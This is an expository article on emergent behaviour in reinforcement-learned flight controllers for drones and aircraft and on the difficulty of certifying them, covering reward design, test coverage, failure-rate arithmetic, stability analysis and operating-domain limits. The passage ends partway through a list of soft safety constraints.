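# Emergent behaviour in learned flight controllers for unmanned aircraft, and how to show that it is safe

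## What emergent behaviour means in a learned flight controller

A learned flight controller is a neural network that turns an aircraft's sensor readings into flight commands and is trained rather than programmed with written rules. Engineers usually train one in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network through trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Such controllers have flown quadrotors, small drones with four propellers, in races and pursuits. Training also tends to produce manoeuvres and habits that nobody specified, which are called emergent behaviour. Many are useful and some are harmful. A few, such as a rudder oscillation in one learned controller, remain unexplained. Emergent behaviour makes it harder to show that an aircraft is safe, because engineers normally check a flight control system against its specification.

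### From the autopilot to the network

An ordinary autopilot is a set of nested control loops. On a quadrotor, the outermost loop compares the aircraft's position with the desired one and outputs a velocity to close the gap. The next loop converts the error in velocity into a tilt of the airframe, and another converts the error in tilt into a rate of rotation. The innermost loop runs fastest and adjusts the motors until the aircraft rotates at that rate. A common rule for these loops is PID control, which adds up three corrections: one proportional to the present error, one to the accumulated error, and one to the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer chooses the weight of each correction and can explain what that correction is for.

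A learned controller typically replaces the outer control loops and keeps the innermost one. In the simulated drone races of *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), by Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, the network commands a thrust and three rotation rates 50 times a second, and a PID loop running 500 times a second tracks the rates. The network in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outputs the same four quantities, which a conventional inner loop converts into motor speeds. Its inputs are nineteen numbers derived from a downward-facing camera, a distance sensor and an inertial unit.

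The terms used in training are easiest to explain with an example. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one quadrotor carrying a rigid circular net to catch another that was learning to escape. Every hundredth of a second, the pursuer's network receives an observation, which consists of its own velocity and orientation, the target's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the walls and the ground. It returns an action, which consists of a thrust and three rates of rotation. The simulator then advances both aircraft by one step and issues a reward. One attempt is an episode, which lasts ten seconds unless a catch, a crash or an exit from the arena ends it sooner. With 1,024 simulated arenas running in parallel, the training completed two billion steps, or some 230 days of simulated flying,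 in about an hour and a half.

Between batches of episodes the algorithm changes the network. During training the network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the simulator draws one action from it. Gavin and colleagues, like most of the groups discussed here, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the network's weights to increase

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right].$$

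Here $A_t$, the advantage, estimates how much better the chosen action turned out than the network's average choice in that situation. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of that action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The update makes actions that turned out well more likely and the others less likely. Clipping, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ in the net-catching work, removes the incentive to move far from the old behaviour because of one batch. The calculation uses only the score and contains no description of good flying.

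After training, engineers freeze the network's weights and connect the network to a real aircraft. The reality gap is any difference between the simulator and real flight. Pasumarti and colleagues prepared for it with domain randomisation, varying the simulated aircraft during training so that the controller tolerates errors in the model. Gavin and colleagues did not use domain randomisation, but still moved their network from simulation to a real quadrotor without further tuning.

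### What a reward fixes and what it leaves open

A compact reward for flying through gates appears in *Dream to Fly* (2025), by Romero, Shenai and colleagues:

$$r_k = b_1\left(\lVert g-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g-p_k\rVert\right)-b_2\lVert\omega_k\rVert .$$

The first term measures progress as the distance to the centre of the next gate, $g$, at the previous step, minus the distance now. The second penalises the drone's rotation rate, $\omega_k$, to discourage sharp control movements. The weights are $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0.01$. The drone gains 10 points for passing a gate and loses 4 for a collision.

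When the progress term is added up over a whole approach, the intermediate distances cancel and only the first and last remain. A drone that starts ten metres from the gate and reaches it collects ten points of progress whether it flies straight, climbs and dives, or swings out to the left. The algorithm counts later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones, which favours speed. The rotation penalty favours smoothness, but only weakly. Turning at one radian per second for fifty steps reduces the score by half a point. The penalty depends only on how fast the drone turns, so a drone that flew the entire leg sideways would score the same as one that kept its camera on the gate.

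Romero and colleagues trained their network only on small camera images, and it consistently turned the drone's camera towards the next gate. Earlier researchers had used a special reward term to produce this behaviour. Romero and colleagues attribute it to the gates being the most informative thing in the image. To test this, they added two gates to the rendered scene that the drone did not have to fly through, then trained a new controller. It divided its view between the required gates and the extra ones. This is decent evidence for their explanation, because a controller that merely tended to look along its flight path would not have shifted its view. The same behaviour appeared on a real quadrotor, although its network still received rendered images instead of camera images.

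Researchers disagree about how much freedom this kind of reward leaves. Pasumarti and colleagues consider the progress term too prescriptive because it discourages the detours a drone needs to get round an obstacle or past a rival. Both views can be right, because a detour doesn't reduce total progress over a complete leg, but each step away from the gate loses points immediately and earns them back later at a discount. A half-trained network that has never completed the detour experiences only the loss. Pasumarti and colleagues based their own reward on the outcome of the race: 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small deductions for violent rotation commands and for crashing. Drones trained against each other with this reward flew fast, overtook and blocked, although it has no term for any of these behaviours.

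Designers who want to leave less of the controller's behaviour open add terms to the reward. The hover reward in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has eight terms, including separate penalties for abrupt changes in thrust and in commanded rotation. Each term rules out some ways of flying. Nobody can list every unwanted way of flying, and if they could, there would be little point in training a network.

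### Defining the term

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that no one specified and that arises from training or from the interaction of controller, aircraft, surroundings and other aircraft. Behaviour is specified if a reward term, a written requirement or a line of code calls for it. No one specifies a learned controller's individual motor commands either, so the term has to be limited to manoeuvres or habits that recur and that an observer could describe.

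*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) cites a different definition from Honderich, in which emergent properties can be neither predicted from the parts nor reduced to them. Unpredictability is a poor test for an engineer because it depends on who is predicting and when. Once an engineer has seen a behaviour in simulation, she can predict it, so by this test it would stop being emergent even though the aircraft still flew the same way. The paper also adopts a scheme by Fromm that counts some forms of emergence as predictable in principle, so not all theorists require emergent behaviour to be unpredictable.

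Another usage reserves the word for what appears only when parts interact. Altmann and colleagues give it a formula. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a test that returns true if a system meets its specification, and let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ be the controllers of $N$ agents, with $\pi$ their combined behaviour. A property is emergent if

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1)\wedge\dots\wedge\mathcal{F}(\pi_N),$$

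that is, if the verdict on the whole differs from the verdict on the parts taken one at a time. The formula might seem to exclude a lone aircraft, but they add that one may treat the environment as a further agent, which brings in a single controller acting on an airframe in moving air. Its real drawback for present purposes is that it registers only a change of verdict. A camera habit that helps the drone through the gates changes no verdict and so escapes it.

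The interaction sense of emergence covers important effects that no test of a single aircraft could reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes agency that emerges in a collective from the emergent behaviour of individual agents, such as locomotion. The broad definition includes both. It is less precise about cause, but that is acceptable to a safety engineer, who needs to examine an unspecified manoeuvre whatever caused it.

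### Faults, chance and learning in flight

A fault is a departure from the design, such as a dead motor, a miswired sensor or a coding error. Emergent behaviour can appear when every component works as designed, so replacing components does not fix it. Safety standards have begun to recognise this kind of harm. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that Altmann and colleagues apply to their own systems, covers risk from "functional insufficiencies", including a specification that fails to capture what its writers intended.

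Emergent behaviour is also different from random output. Training relies heavily on chance, because the network has to try varied actions to find better ones, but engineers generally remove the randomness afterwards. Seong and Shim (2023), in *TempFuser*, trained a network to dogfight in a commercial combat simulator. The network drew its commands at random from a distribution during training but used only the mean during evaluation, so the same recent history always produced the same command. The aircraft still flew acrobatic manoeuvres that the network had learned without any demonstration from a pilot. A deterministic controller will repeat a flight if every condition repeats, but the flight can still be hard to predict because each command changes the situation the network receives next. Often the only practical way to find out what the controller will do is to run it. Neidhoefer (2007),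 in *Determinism and autonomy in the National Airspace System*, argued that determinism is an important quality in autonomous aircraft. It is fairly easy to obtain in a network with fixed weights, but it does not prevent unexpected behaviour.

Some learned controllers keep learning in flight. Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022), in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems*, describe the largest programme to test this, which NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B fighter. The first flights used networks trained beforehand. By 2003 a network was updating its model of the aircraft in flight, though the controls did not yet use the result, and from 2006 a network that kept adapting fed directly into the control commands. In tests with structural damage, the adapting network generally improved pitch control considerably. With faults in the control surfaces, the results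 ranged from slight improvement to a tendency towards roll oscillation, in which pilot and aircraft keep overcorrecting for each other. Emami and colleagues list unpredictable behaviour under unexpected conditions among the programme's main lessons.

A network with frozen weights cannot drift in that way. Some networks carry an internal memory from one step to the next, so their response to a given reading may change during a flight. This is not learning as long as the weights stay fixed, and the aircraft still flies with the same controller that engineers tested.

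### A net with two sides

The pursuer drone that Gavin and colleagues trained earned 10 points for a catch and lost 30 for crashing or leaving the arena. It also lost small amounts for distance from the target, for contact with the other drone's body and for violent commands. The reward did not depend on which way the pursuer faced, but it learned to turn towards the target, which presents the largest area of net and improves the chance of a catch. It also learned to use both sides of the net so that, without turning round, it could catch a target that had slipped behind it. It made some catches while rolled past 45 degrees. These behaviours were observed in simulated chases and are reported without a count of how often each occurred. In a real arena of eight metres by eight by five, a physical pursuer flew for 28 seconds against a simulated target and caught it seven times.

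The same training also produced unwanted behaviour. An evader in a walled arena quickly learns to stay close to the walls, where a pursuer risks a penalty for leaving the arena, so the researchers had to add a buffer zone that penalised the evader for entering it. A stranger result appeared when they tested the pursuer against a hovering target. They compared it with two hand-written guidance rules: pure pursuit, which heads straight for the target's current position, and fast-response proportional navigation, which is descended from a missile guidance law. The figures are catch rates over 10,000 simulated episodes for each pairing, and a separate pursuer was trained for each arena size.

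| Pursuer | Hovering target, small arena | Learned evader, small arena | Hovering target, large arena | Learned evader, large arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 96.4% | 58.3% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.4% | 37.7% | 97.5% | 49.2% |
| Learned controller | 90.7% | 78.8% | 20.7% | 66.5% |

The learned controller was clearly the best against an agile opponent, but it mostly failed to catch a stationary one in the large arena before time ran out. Gavin and colleagues attribute this to training only against a fleeing opponent and to observations that contain no history, so the network cannot detect that the target is staying still. That seems plausible, though they did not retrain with hovering targets to confirm it.

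### Manoeuvres beyond the stall

A fixed-wing aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its reference axis and the oncoming air. Past a certain angle the wing stalls, and the forces become hard to model and control. Aerobatic model aircraft fly beyond this angle to hang from their propellers or reverse direction in very little space. Clarke, Fletcher and colleagues (2023) wanted small drones to have the same ability in confined spaces. In *Reinforcement Learning Derived High-Alpha Aerobatic Manoeuvres for Fixed Wing Operation*, they trained networks to find the manoeuvres without defining them in advance.

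Their first task was to lose as much height as possible within a fixed forward distance. A reward proportional to the descent, $z$, has an obvious loophole, which is a vertical dive. So they worked through the ways in which a network might collect the reward without doing anything useful, and arrived at

$$R = \frac{(1-w_\theta|\theta|)\,z}{k\,\bigl(1+w_c(z_{\max}-z)\bigr)},\qquad k=\frac{\lVert v_{\text{end}}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_0\rVert^2}.$$

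The factor containing the final pitch angle $\theta$ rewards a level exit. Dividing by $k$, the ratio of final to initial kinetic energy, removes the advantage of arriving fast. The controller could still dive and then climb steeply to lose speed, so the term in $w_c$ penalises any climb back from the lowest point, $z_{\max}$. Looping, or flying back past the start, ended the episode with a penalty of 1,000 points. The designers foresaw all of these exploits without specifying any of them, which is a good reason not to make surprise part of the definition of emergent behaviour.

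In the run that Clarke and colleagues present, the weight on pitch was zero, and the aircraft finished nose-up. They think the high angle of attack raised the score by dissipating energy. The controller also opened the throttle at the start of the descent, probably because this makes the elevator more effective and brings the nose down faster.

A second task was to go from level flight into a hover with little gain in height. The expected solution was a sharp pull-up, and the final controller flew one, gaining about ten metres and ending with slightly too much forward speed to count as hovering. During training, however, some runs produced an unforeseen manoeuvre in which the aircraft pitched its nose down, swung through extreme negative angles of attack and came out pointing upwards, well below its starting height and sometimes very near a hover. This manoeuvre scores better than the pull-up,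 but it never succeeded in a final evaluation with the randomness switched off, usually because the aircraft had too little momentum.

All of this happened in a simulation restricted to motion in a vertical plane. The wind-tunnel measurements behind the model extended only to the beginning of the stalled regime, and the rest came from curves in other references. Clarke and colleagues wonder whether the nose-down entry is physically possible. An emergent manoeuvre may exploit a real property of the aircraft or an error in the simulator, and the reward is the same in both cases.

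### A traffic pattern without a programmer

Emergent behaviour does not require learning. Andy Lacher of NASA described to Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) a case study of Zipline's delivery operation, in which a few people supervise many drones. The drones formed a traffic pattern as they came in to land, although nobody had programmed them to. The system contained no AI. Each aircraft followed deterministic rules, and the pattern arose from how those rules interacted in shared airspace. Lacher and his co-authors called this "emergent autonomy" and judged the behaviour safe, although nobody could have determined it in advance. This account is an engineer's recollection in an interview, so it is weaker evidence than flight records would be. The mechanism is fairly familiar, though. *Impact of Traffic-Following on Order of Autonomous Airspace Operations*, a NASA study, also examines how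 traffic order arises among aircraft that each choose their own route.

Agents can also interact badly when their behaviour is not learned. Altmann and colleagues put two agents on a grid, with a narrow passage between each agent and its goal. In one version, trained networks controlled the agents. In the other, a conventional route planner planned each agent's path without considering the other agent. Both versions produced unwanted effects, some of them potentially critical to safety. A planner that works properly for one agent can therefore cause problems when two agents interact, which is one reason why assuring a group of aircraft takes more than assuring each aircraft separately.

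Whether a behaviour came from training or from traffic, whoever approves the aircraft needs to know both whether it is safe and whether it achieves the task, because it can do one without the other. The vertical dive that Clarke and colleagues ruled out would have met the original objective better than any sensible descent, but it could have broken the airframe. The net-carrying pursuer stayed in the air and within its limits, but against a hovering target in the large arena it ran out of time in 74% of its episodes without completing its task.

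## Why test hours and existing airworthiness rules do not settle the matter

Regulators approve conventional flight software mainly by checking it against written requirements, and hours of successful flying add confidence. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for a learned controller, because very little of what is inside the network can be traced to a requirement, and demonstrating a low accident rate can take more flying than any test programme could complete.

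### From requirement to code

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA. Goodloe describes the process around it in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers begin with requirements and a hazard analysis, and refine both into a specification of exactly what the software must do. Typically, the specification requires that if a condition $\psi$ holds when the program starts, a condition $\varphi$ holds when it finishes. Goodloe calls such a specification actionable, and it also defines what counts as a mistake. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, from a tool that generates code for safety monitors. The generated function for the sign of a number returned 1 for zero, which they could call a bug because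 the tool's own definition gave 0.

Engineers then trace each piece of design and code back to a requirement or to the hazard analysis. Suppose the autopilot must always roll the aircraft towards level. Testers write tests from this requirement, perhaps at 10 degrees of left bank and 45 degrees of right bank, and record which parts of the code run. If the code also contains a branch that reverses the roll command above 60 degrees of bank, neither test reaches it, and the coverage record shows a gap. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that such a gap means either that a requirement is missing or that the code does something nobody specified.

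The standard requires more test coverage for software whose failure could do more harm. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a decision requires both "bank exceeds 30 degrees" and "autopilot engaged", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. Changing either condition alone from the first test changes the outcome.

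*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) quotes DO-178C on the purpose of verification. Besides showing that software meets its requirements, verification must provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Unintended functionality is anything a system does that no requirement calls for. Much emergent behaviour fits that description, including useful habits such as turning the camera towards the next gate.

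### Full coverage of a faulty network

The program that runs a network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and repeats this for each layer. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in training slides that this code stays the same while the weights, and therefore the behaviour, vary with the training. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) compares the program to an interpreter for a set of learnt rules. A developer could develop the interpreter to the strictest level of DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard, and still not know what the control system would do.

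Tracing the weights to requirements doesn't work either. An engineer can explain why a PID controller has a certain proportional gain, but no layer, neuron or weight in a neural network represents a design choice that can be traced to a specific requirement, as Cofer (2023) notes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

One might still hope to find surplus behaviour by checking that the tests activate every neuron. A toy network shows why this fails. Let $x$ be the bank angle in degrees and $u$ the commanded roll rate in degrees per second, both positive to the right. The network has three neurons:

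$$h_1=\max(0,x),\quad h_2=\max(0,-x),\quad h_3=\max(0,x-40),$$

$$u=-h_1+h_2+3h_3 .$$

| Bank angle $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Command $u$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10°/s | Rolls towards level |
| 45° | 45 | 0 | 5 | −30°/s | Rolls towards level |
| 70° | 70 | 0 | 30 | +20°/s | Rolls further over |

Together, the tests at −10 and 45 degrees switch every neuron both on and off, and each test produces a correct command. Coverage is therefore complete, yet beyond 60 degrees the network rolls the aircraft further over. In the conventional program the same fault was in a separate branch that the tests had not run, but in the network it comes from the sum of three neurons that the tests had already exercised. A person can find the fault by reading three weights, but has little chance of finding it by reading thousands.

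This agrees with what researchers have found on real networks. Goodloe considers full neuron coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites studies in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily reveal more faults, and recommends measuring coverage of hazards and rule violations instead. According to NIST's slides, the Level A criterion cannot be used for neural networks at all, whereas *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes the structural coverage objectives as achievable but generally unrepresentative. The second description is more exact, because a tester can cover the code but learns almost nothing from doing so about how the controller flies.

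Some engineers have tried to apply the standard to a trained network by treating the network as a low-level requirement. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) does this for a vision system assessed against Level C objectives, and leaves out structural coverage as unrepresentative. Engineers can then check whether the installed software faithfully reproduces the trained network, but this check cannot expose a surplus function in the network, because the network is its own specification. They have to look for surplus functions by testing against the requirements one level up, with a representative set of data.

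There are two exceptions. Cofer observes that at Level D, where a failure has only minor consequences, the standard treats software as a black box and requires almost nothing about unintended functions. He also thinks a small network with a few bounded numerical inputs could meet stricter levels through mathematical proof or extremely dense testing. He describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network of roughly this kind, which always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction but failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. The analysts found this failure by checking a particular property of the network's output, which coverage alone would not have prompted them to do.

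### The arithmetic of test hours

If inspection cannot explain the network, an obvious alternative is to fly it until its record speaks for itself. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of flying $n$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The largest rate that still gives such a record at least a 5% chance satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

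This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ failure-free hours. Five hundred hours without a failure are therefore compatible with an average of one failure every 167 hours. The aircraft may be much safer than that, but a test of this length can't show it.

The target failure rate depends on the aircraft and on how bad the failure would be. For large airliners, American and European guidance limits each catastrophic failure condition to about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The limit is about $10^{-5}$ for "major" failures, which significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. For small aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance sets the limit for catastrophic failures at $10^{-6}$ on the lightest single-engine piston types.

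| Aircraft and failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large airliner, catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |
| Light single-engine piston aeroplane, catastrophic | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 342 years |
| Large airliner, major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |

No single target failure rate applies to all unmanned aircraft. Authorities consider the aircraft's size and the people it could hit, so a small drone over empty land may have a much looser target than an airliner. If the target is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, a large operator could do the required flying. A hundred drones flying around the clock would complete 300,000 hours in about four months. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to roughly 474,000 hours.

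Regulators approve airliners without expecting the manufacturer to fly three billion hours first. Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from the components. For software, they rely on the DO-178C process, which assigns no failure rate. That process does not work for a neural network, and flight testing alone cannot supply the missing confidence.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. Learned controllers tend to violate this assumption because their failures may cluster in a few conditions. Suppose that strong gusts make up 1% of the flying in service, and that the controller fails only in those gusts, once every ten hours. Its average failure rate is then $0.01\times0.1=0.001$ per hour, but a test team that stays on the ground on gusty days could fly any number of hours without seeing a failure. Similarly, testing the net-carrying pursuer from the previous section only against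 fleeing targets would have missed its poor results against hovering ones.

The controller must also stay the same while test hours accumulate. When a programmer changes one function in conventional software, traceability helps to identify the requirements it affects and the tests to repeat. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, and the new network may fly worse in situations that the old one handled well. Unless the developer can show that the two behave alike, they must start counting hours again from zero.

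Simulation can accumulate flight hours quickly, but it would bound only the failure rate of the simulated aircraft. The training run for the pursuer simulated flight about 3,700 times faster than real time. At that speed, a hundred such machines could complete three billion hours in a little under a year, and methods for estimating rare failures need far fewer runs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, states that testing and simulation may not be relevant to real-world deployment, provide no formal guarantees and often lack adequate measures of coverage.

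### Why the next flight may differ

All testing relies on inference. If an aircraft handles well in crosswinds of 10 and 20 knots, engineers expect it to handle well at 15, and for a conventional design they can usually explain why. Wojton and Porter, in a briefing for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, argue that testers cannot make valid inferences of this kind without a model of how the system makes its decisions. Such inferences are hard to make about a learned flight controller for several technical reasons.

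One difficulty is the number of inputs. The fall-recovery network described earlier takes nineteen numbers as input. Dividing each into only ten steps gives $10^{19}$ combinations, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about 317,000 years. Many of these combinations are physically impossible, but ten steps is also very coarse. Adding other aircraft makes the problem worse. The Center for Air Transportation Systems Research (2025) at George Mason University considers complete testing of interacting components over time prohibitively expensive, even in simulation. It also says that modern accidents increasingly result from emergent behaviour in systems where no component had failed.

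*Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* adds that test results may not be repeatable if a system keeps learning. Freezing the weights solves this problem but does not change the number of combinations.

Feedback makes small errors matter, because each command affects the next sensor reading. Suppose a controller runs 100 times a second and, in some corner of the flight envelope, each step multiplies any error by 1.02. An error of 0.01 degrees grows to half a degree in two seconds and to about 28 degrees in four. If each step multiplied the error by 0.98 instead, it would shrink towards zero. A test of single commands can hardly distinguish the two cases, because the commands differ so little.

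An error can also carry the aircraft into a situation that was rare in the network's training. Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that new inputs may activate neurons in novel combinations and lead to unexpected, potentially dangerous outputs. His team at Collins Aerospace used this effect deliberately to create an example of an unsafe component. They took a network that estimated an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images and trained it only on morning images. They then ran it at four in the afternoon, and a separate monitor had to intervene.

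Such a change in lighting is at least visible in the data. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, concerns cases where the underlying dynamics change while the data remain within their normal distribution. An aircraft's speed and attitude, for instance, could stay within their usual ranges after its controls had begun to respond differently. A check for unfamiliar readings alone would miss this.

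### Stable on paper

Control engineers have a well-established way to examine feedback, and it applies to networks too. They choose a steady flight condition and replace the aircraft's nonlinear equations with a linear approximation for small departures from it,

$$\dot{x}=Ax+Bu,\qquad u=-Kx .$$

Here $x$ is the vector of departures, $u$ the control inputs, and $K$ the controller's gains. The departures shrink to zero if every eigenvalue of $A-BK$ has a negative real part. For a learned controller, engineers can obtain $K$ by measuring how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each input. They can then calculate stability margins, such as how far the gain could rise before the aircraft began to oscillate.

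The result holds only near the chosen condition. In the toy network example, if the aircraft follows its roll command perfectly, then $\dot{x}=u$. Near level flight $u=-x$, so a small bank decays smoothly and the linear check passes. But a check at level flight cannot detect that the slope of the network's response changes from −1 to +2 at 40 degrees, or that above 60 degrees the bank grows until the aircraft rolls over.

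Even a controller that is linear throughout can fail when the control surfaces reach the limits of their travel. Suppose a naturally unstable aircraft has a pitch error that obeys $\dot{x}=x+u$, with $x$ in degrees and time in seconds. The command $u=-3x$ gives $\dot{x}=-2x$, which is stable. But suppose the elevator can supply at most 5 degrees per second of correction. From an error of 4 degrees, full elevator gives $\dot{x}=4-5=-1$ and the aircraft recovers. From 6 degrees, it gives $\dot{x}=6-5=+1$ and the error keeps growing, whatever the gain.

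Conventional designs also have these problems. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) lists the usual simplifications in a standard missile autopilot: linear dynamics, no interaction between the pitch, yaw and roll channels, and an actuator model without limits on how far or how fast the fins move. Engineers tune the autopilot's gains at selected combinations of speed, altitude and airflow angle, then interpolate between them. They therefore know how the gains vary between the points they have checked, whereas a network's response there is whatever training produced. Gaudet's learned controller also handles pitch, yaw and roll in a single network, so checking one channel at a time could miss interactions.

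Repeating the linear check at many flight conditions is worthwhile, since a failure at any of them is a good reason to reject the controller. A pass is weaker evidence, because the check does not cover the conditions between those tested, or violent manoeuvres that carry the aircraft quickly from one condition to another. Learned controllers are attractive partly because they can fly such manoeuvres.

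### Rules written for a predictable aircraft

NATO's STANAG 4671, an airworthiness code for fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kilograms, excludes non-deterministic flight from its scope, meaning flight in which the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. Compliance with the code therefore cannot establish that such aircraft are airworthy, although the exclusion does not ban them. NATO has revised the code since its first edition in 2009, so an applicant needs to confirm the wording in the edition that the approving authority applies.

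Whether a learned controller falls under the exclusion depends on what the crew needs to predict, not only on whether its weights are frozen. A network that holds a commanded course and height may be predictable enough even if nobody can predict each elevator movement, but one that chooses its own path while chasing another aircraft probably is not.

Civil rules contain a similar assumption about people. Under US regulations, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and may break any flight rule to the extent an emergency requires. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether a human who cannot intervene in time still has that authority, and whether a learned system may decide to break a rule. More testing cannot answer either question. European and American bodies are drafting rules for learned components, but the existing rules were mostly written for a human pilot or a fully specified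 program.

### The comparison with human pilots

Defenders of learned controllers can reply that nobody verifies a human pilot exhaustively either. An examiner watches a candidate fly a sample of manoeuvres, asks some questions and issues a licence, without tracing the workings of the pilot's brain to requirements or demanding three billion hours of flying. Researchers have therefore proposed licensing learned components that replace a human.

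The comparison with human pilots is a fair objection to demanding complete knowledge of how a network works internally, and in some respects it favours the network. A frozen network does not tire, and engineers can test it in millions of simulated emergencies, which no examiner could do with a person. Every copy is identical, so flight hours from the whole fleet count as evidence about one controller, as long as its weights and operating conditions stay the same.

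A pilot's licence requires more than a flying test. Goodloe points out that candidates must also reach a minimum age and often spend years under supervision, during which those who cannot cope with critical situations drop out. Researchers do not fully understand what this experience contributes, so they cannot yet reproduce it for a machine. Examiners are also familiar enough with people to assume that a candidate who lands well in light rain will not roll inverted because the runway is a slightly different colour. Cofer's morning-trained example suggests that nobody can assume this about a network.

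Identical copies also have a drawback, because every aircraft with the same network has the same flaws, whereas pilots make different mistakes. One unusual weather system could expose a shared flaw across the fleet in an afternoon. Licensed pilots also normally fly aircraft whose control software has already passed the checks described above. A network that replaces this software does the autopilot's job, so it seems reasonable to judge it by the autopilot's standards. The case for a licence is stronger where the network makes decisions a pilot would otherwise make, such as where to land after an engine failure.

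Goodloe recommends using machine learning where engineers can write an actionable specification. By that standard, flight control is a better candidate than vision. Nobody can define precisely which arrangements of pixels show a hummingbird, but an engineer can specify a minimum height, a maximum bank angle and a minimum distance from other aircraft. She can set these limits without knowing in advance what new manoeuvres the controller will use to stay within them.

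## Setting the limits and success criteria, and analysing hazards

An engineer who has to show that a learned controller is safe must first write down what the aircraft must never do and what it has to achieve, precisely enough that a tester can tell whether a given flight passed. A useful example is "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test in which a learned wingman flies up to a crewed leader and joins it in formation, a manoeuvre pilots call a rejoin. Researchers led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote its limits and analysed its hazards before anyone had built the system (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*).

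### The operating domain

The operating domain is the stated range of weather, speeds, places, traffic and faults in which the aircraft may fly under the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues restricted Have Leash to daylight, good visibility and a preset band of altitudes over a test range. The leader would fly a pre-planned manoeuvre, and the only other aircraft nearby would be taking photographs from a safe distance. The network would have control only from when an engineer on board switched it on until the engineer switched it off.

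Each entry in an operating domain needs a measurable boundary, a way to detect when the aircraft crosses it, and a response. The Have Leash entry for traffic has a clear response. If another aircraft comes close, the human pilot aboard the wingman takes over until that aircraft has moved away. The entry for the leader's flying is weaker, because it requires only safety under "reasonable" speeds, turn rates and altitudes. A tester could check a range such as 250 to 350 knots with up to 30 degrees of bank, and the designers could train the network over the same range. A drone with nobody aboard would also need an automatic response, such as returning to base.

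### Hard limits and soft preferences

A hard limit is a condition the aircraft must never break. Engineers often write one as a margin that must not fall below zero. If $d$ is the distance between wingman and leader and $d_{\min}$ is the minimum separation, the limit is $d-d_{\min}\ge 0$. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, wrote altitude limits in the same form for flights of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests flight control software. With the altitude $H$ in feet, they were

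$$H-18{,}700\ge 0,\qquad 22{,}700-H\ge 0 .$$

A geofence is a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross, and its margin is the distance left before the aircraft reaches it. The aircraft meets all its limits if its smallest margin is not negative.

The engineer also has to say whether a limit applies to the command or to the aircraft's response. In one X-62 flight, the software kept the commanded load factor (the g-force felt by the pilot) between 0.2 and 4. The measured load still went past the limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft takes time to respond. That did no harm in the test, but if an airframe starts to suffer damage at 4 g, the engineer has to cap the command below 4 g.

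Some rules are worth following even though a brief breach is tolerable. A wingman that passes quickly through the leader's jet wash may come to no harm, whereas one that stays there wears out faster and may lose control. Hobbs and colleagues call such rules soft safety constraints and list four for Have Leash:

- Within 500 feet of the leader, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail.
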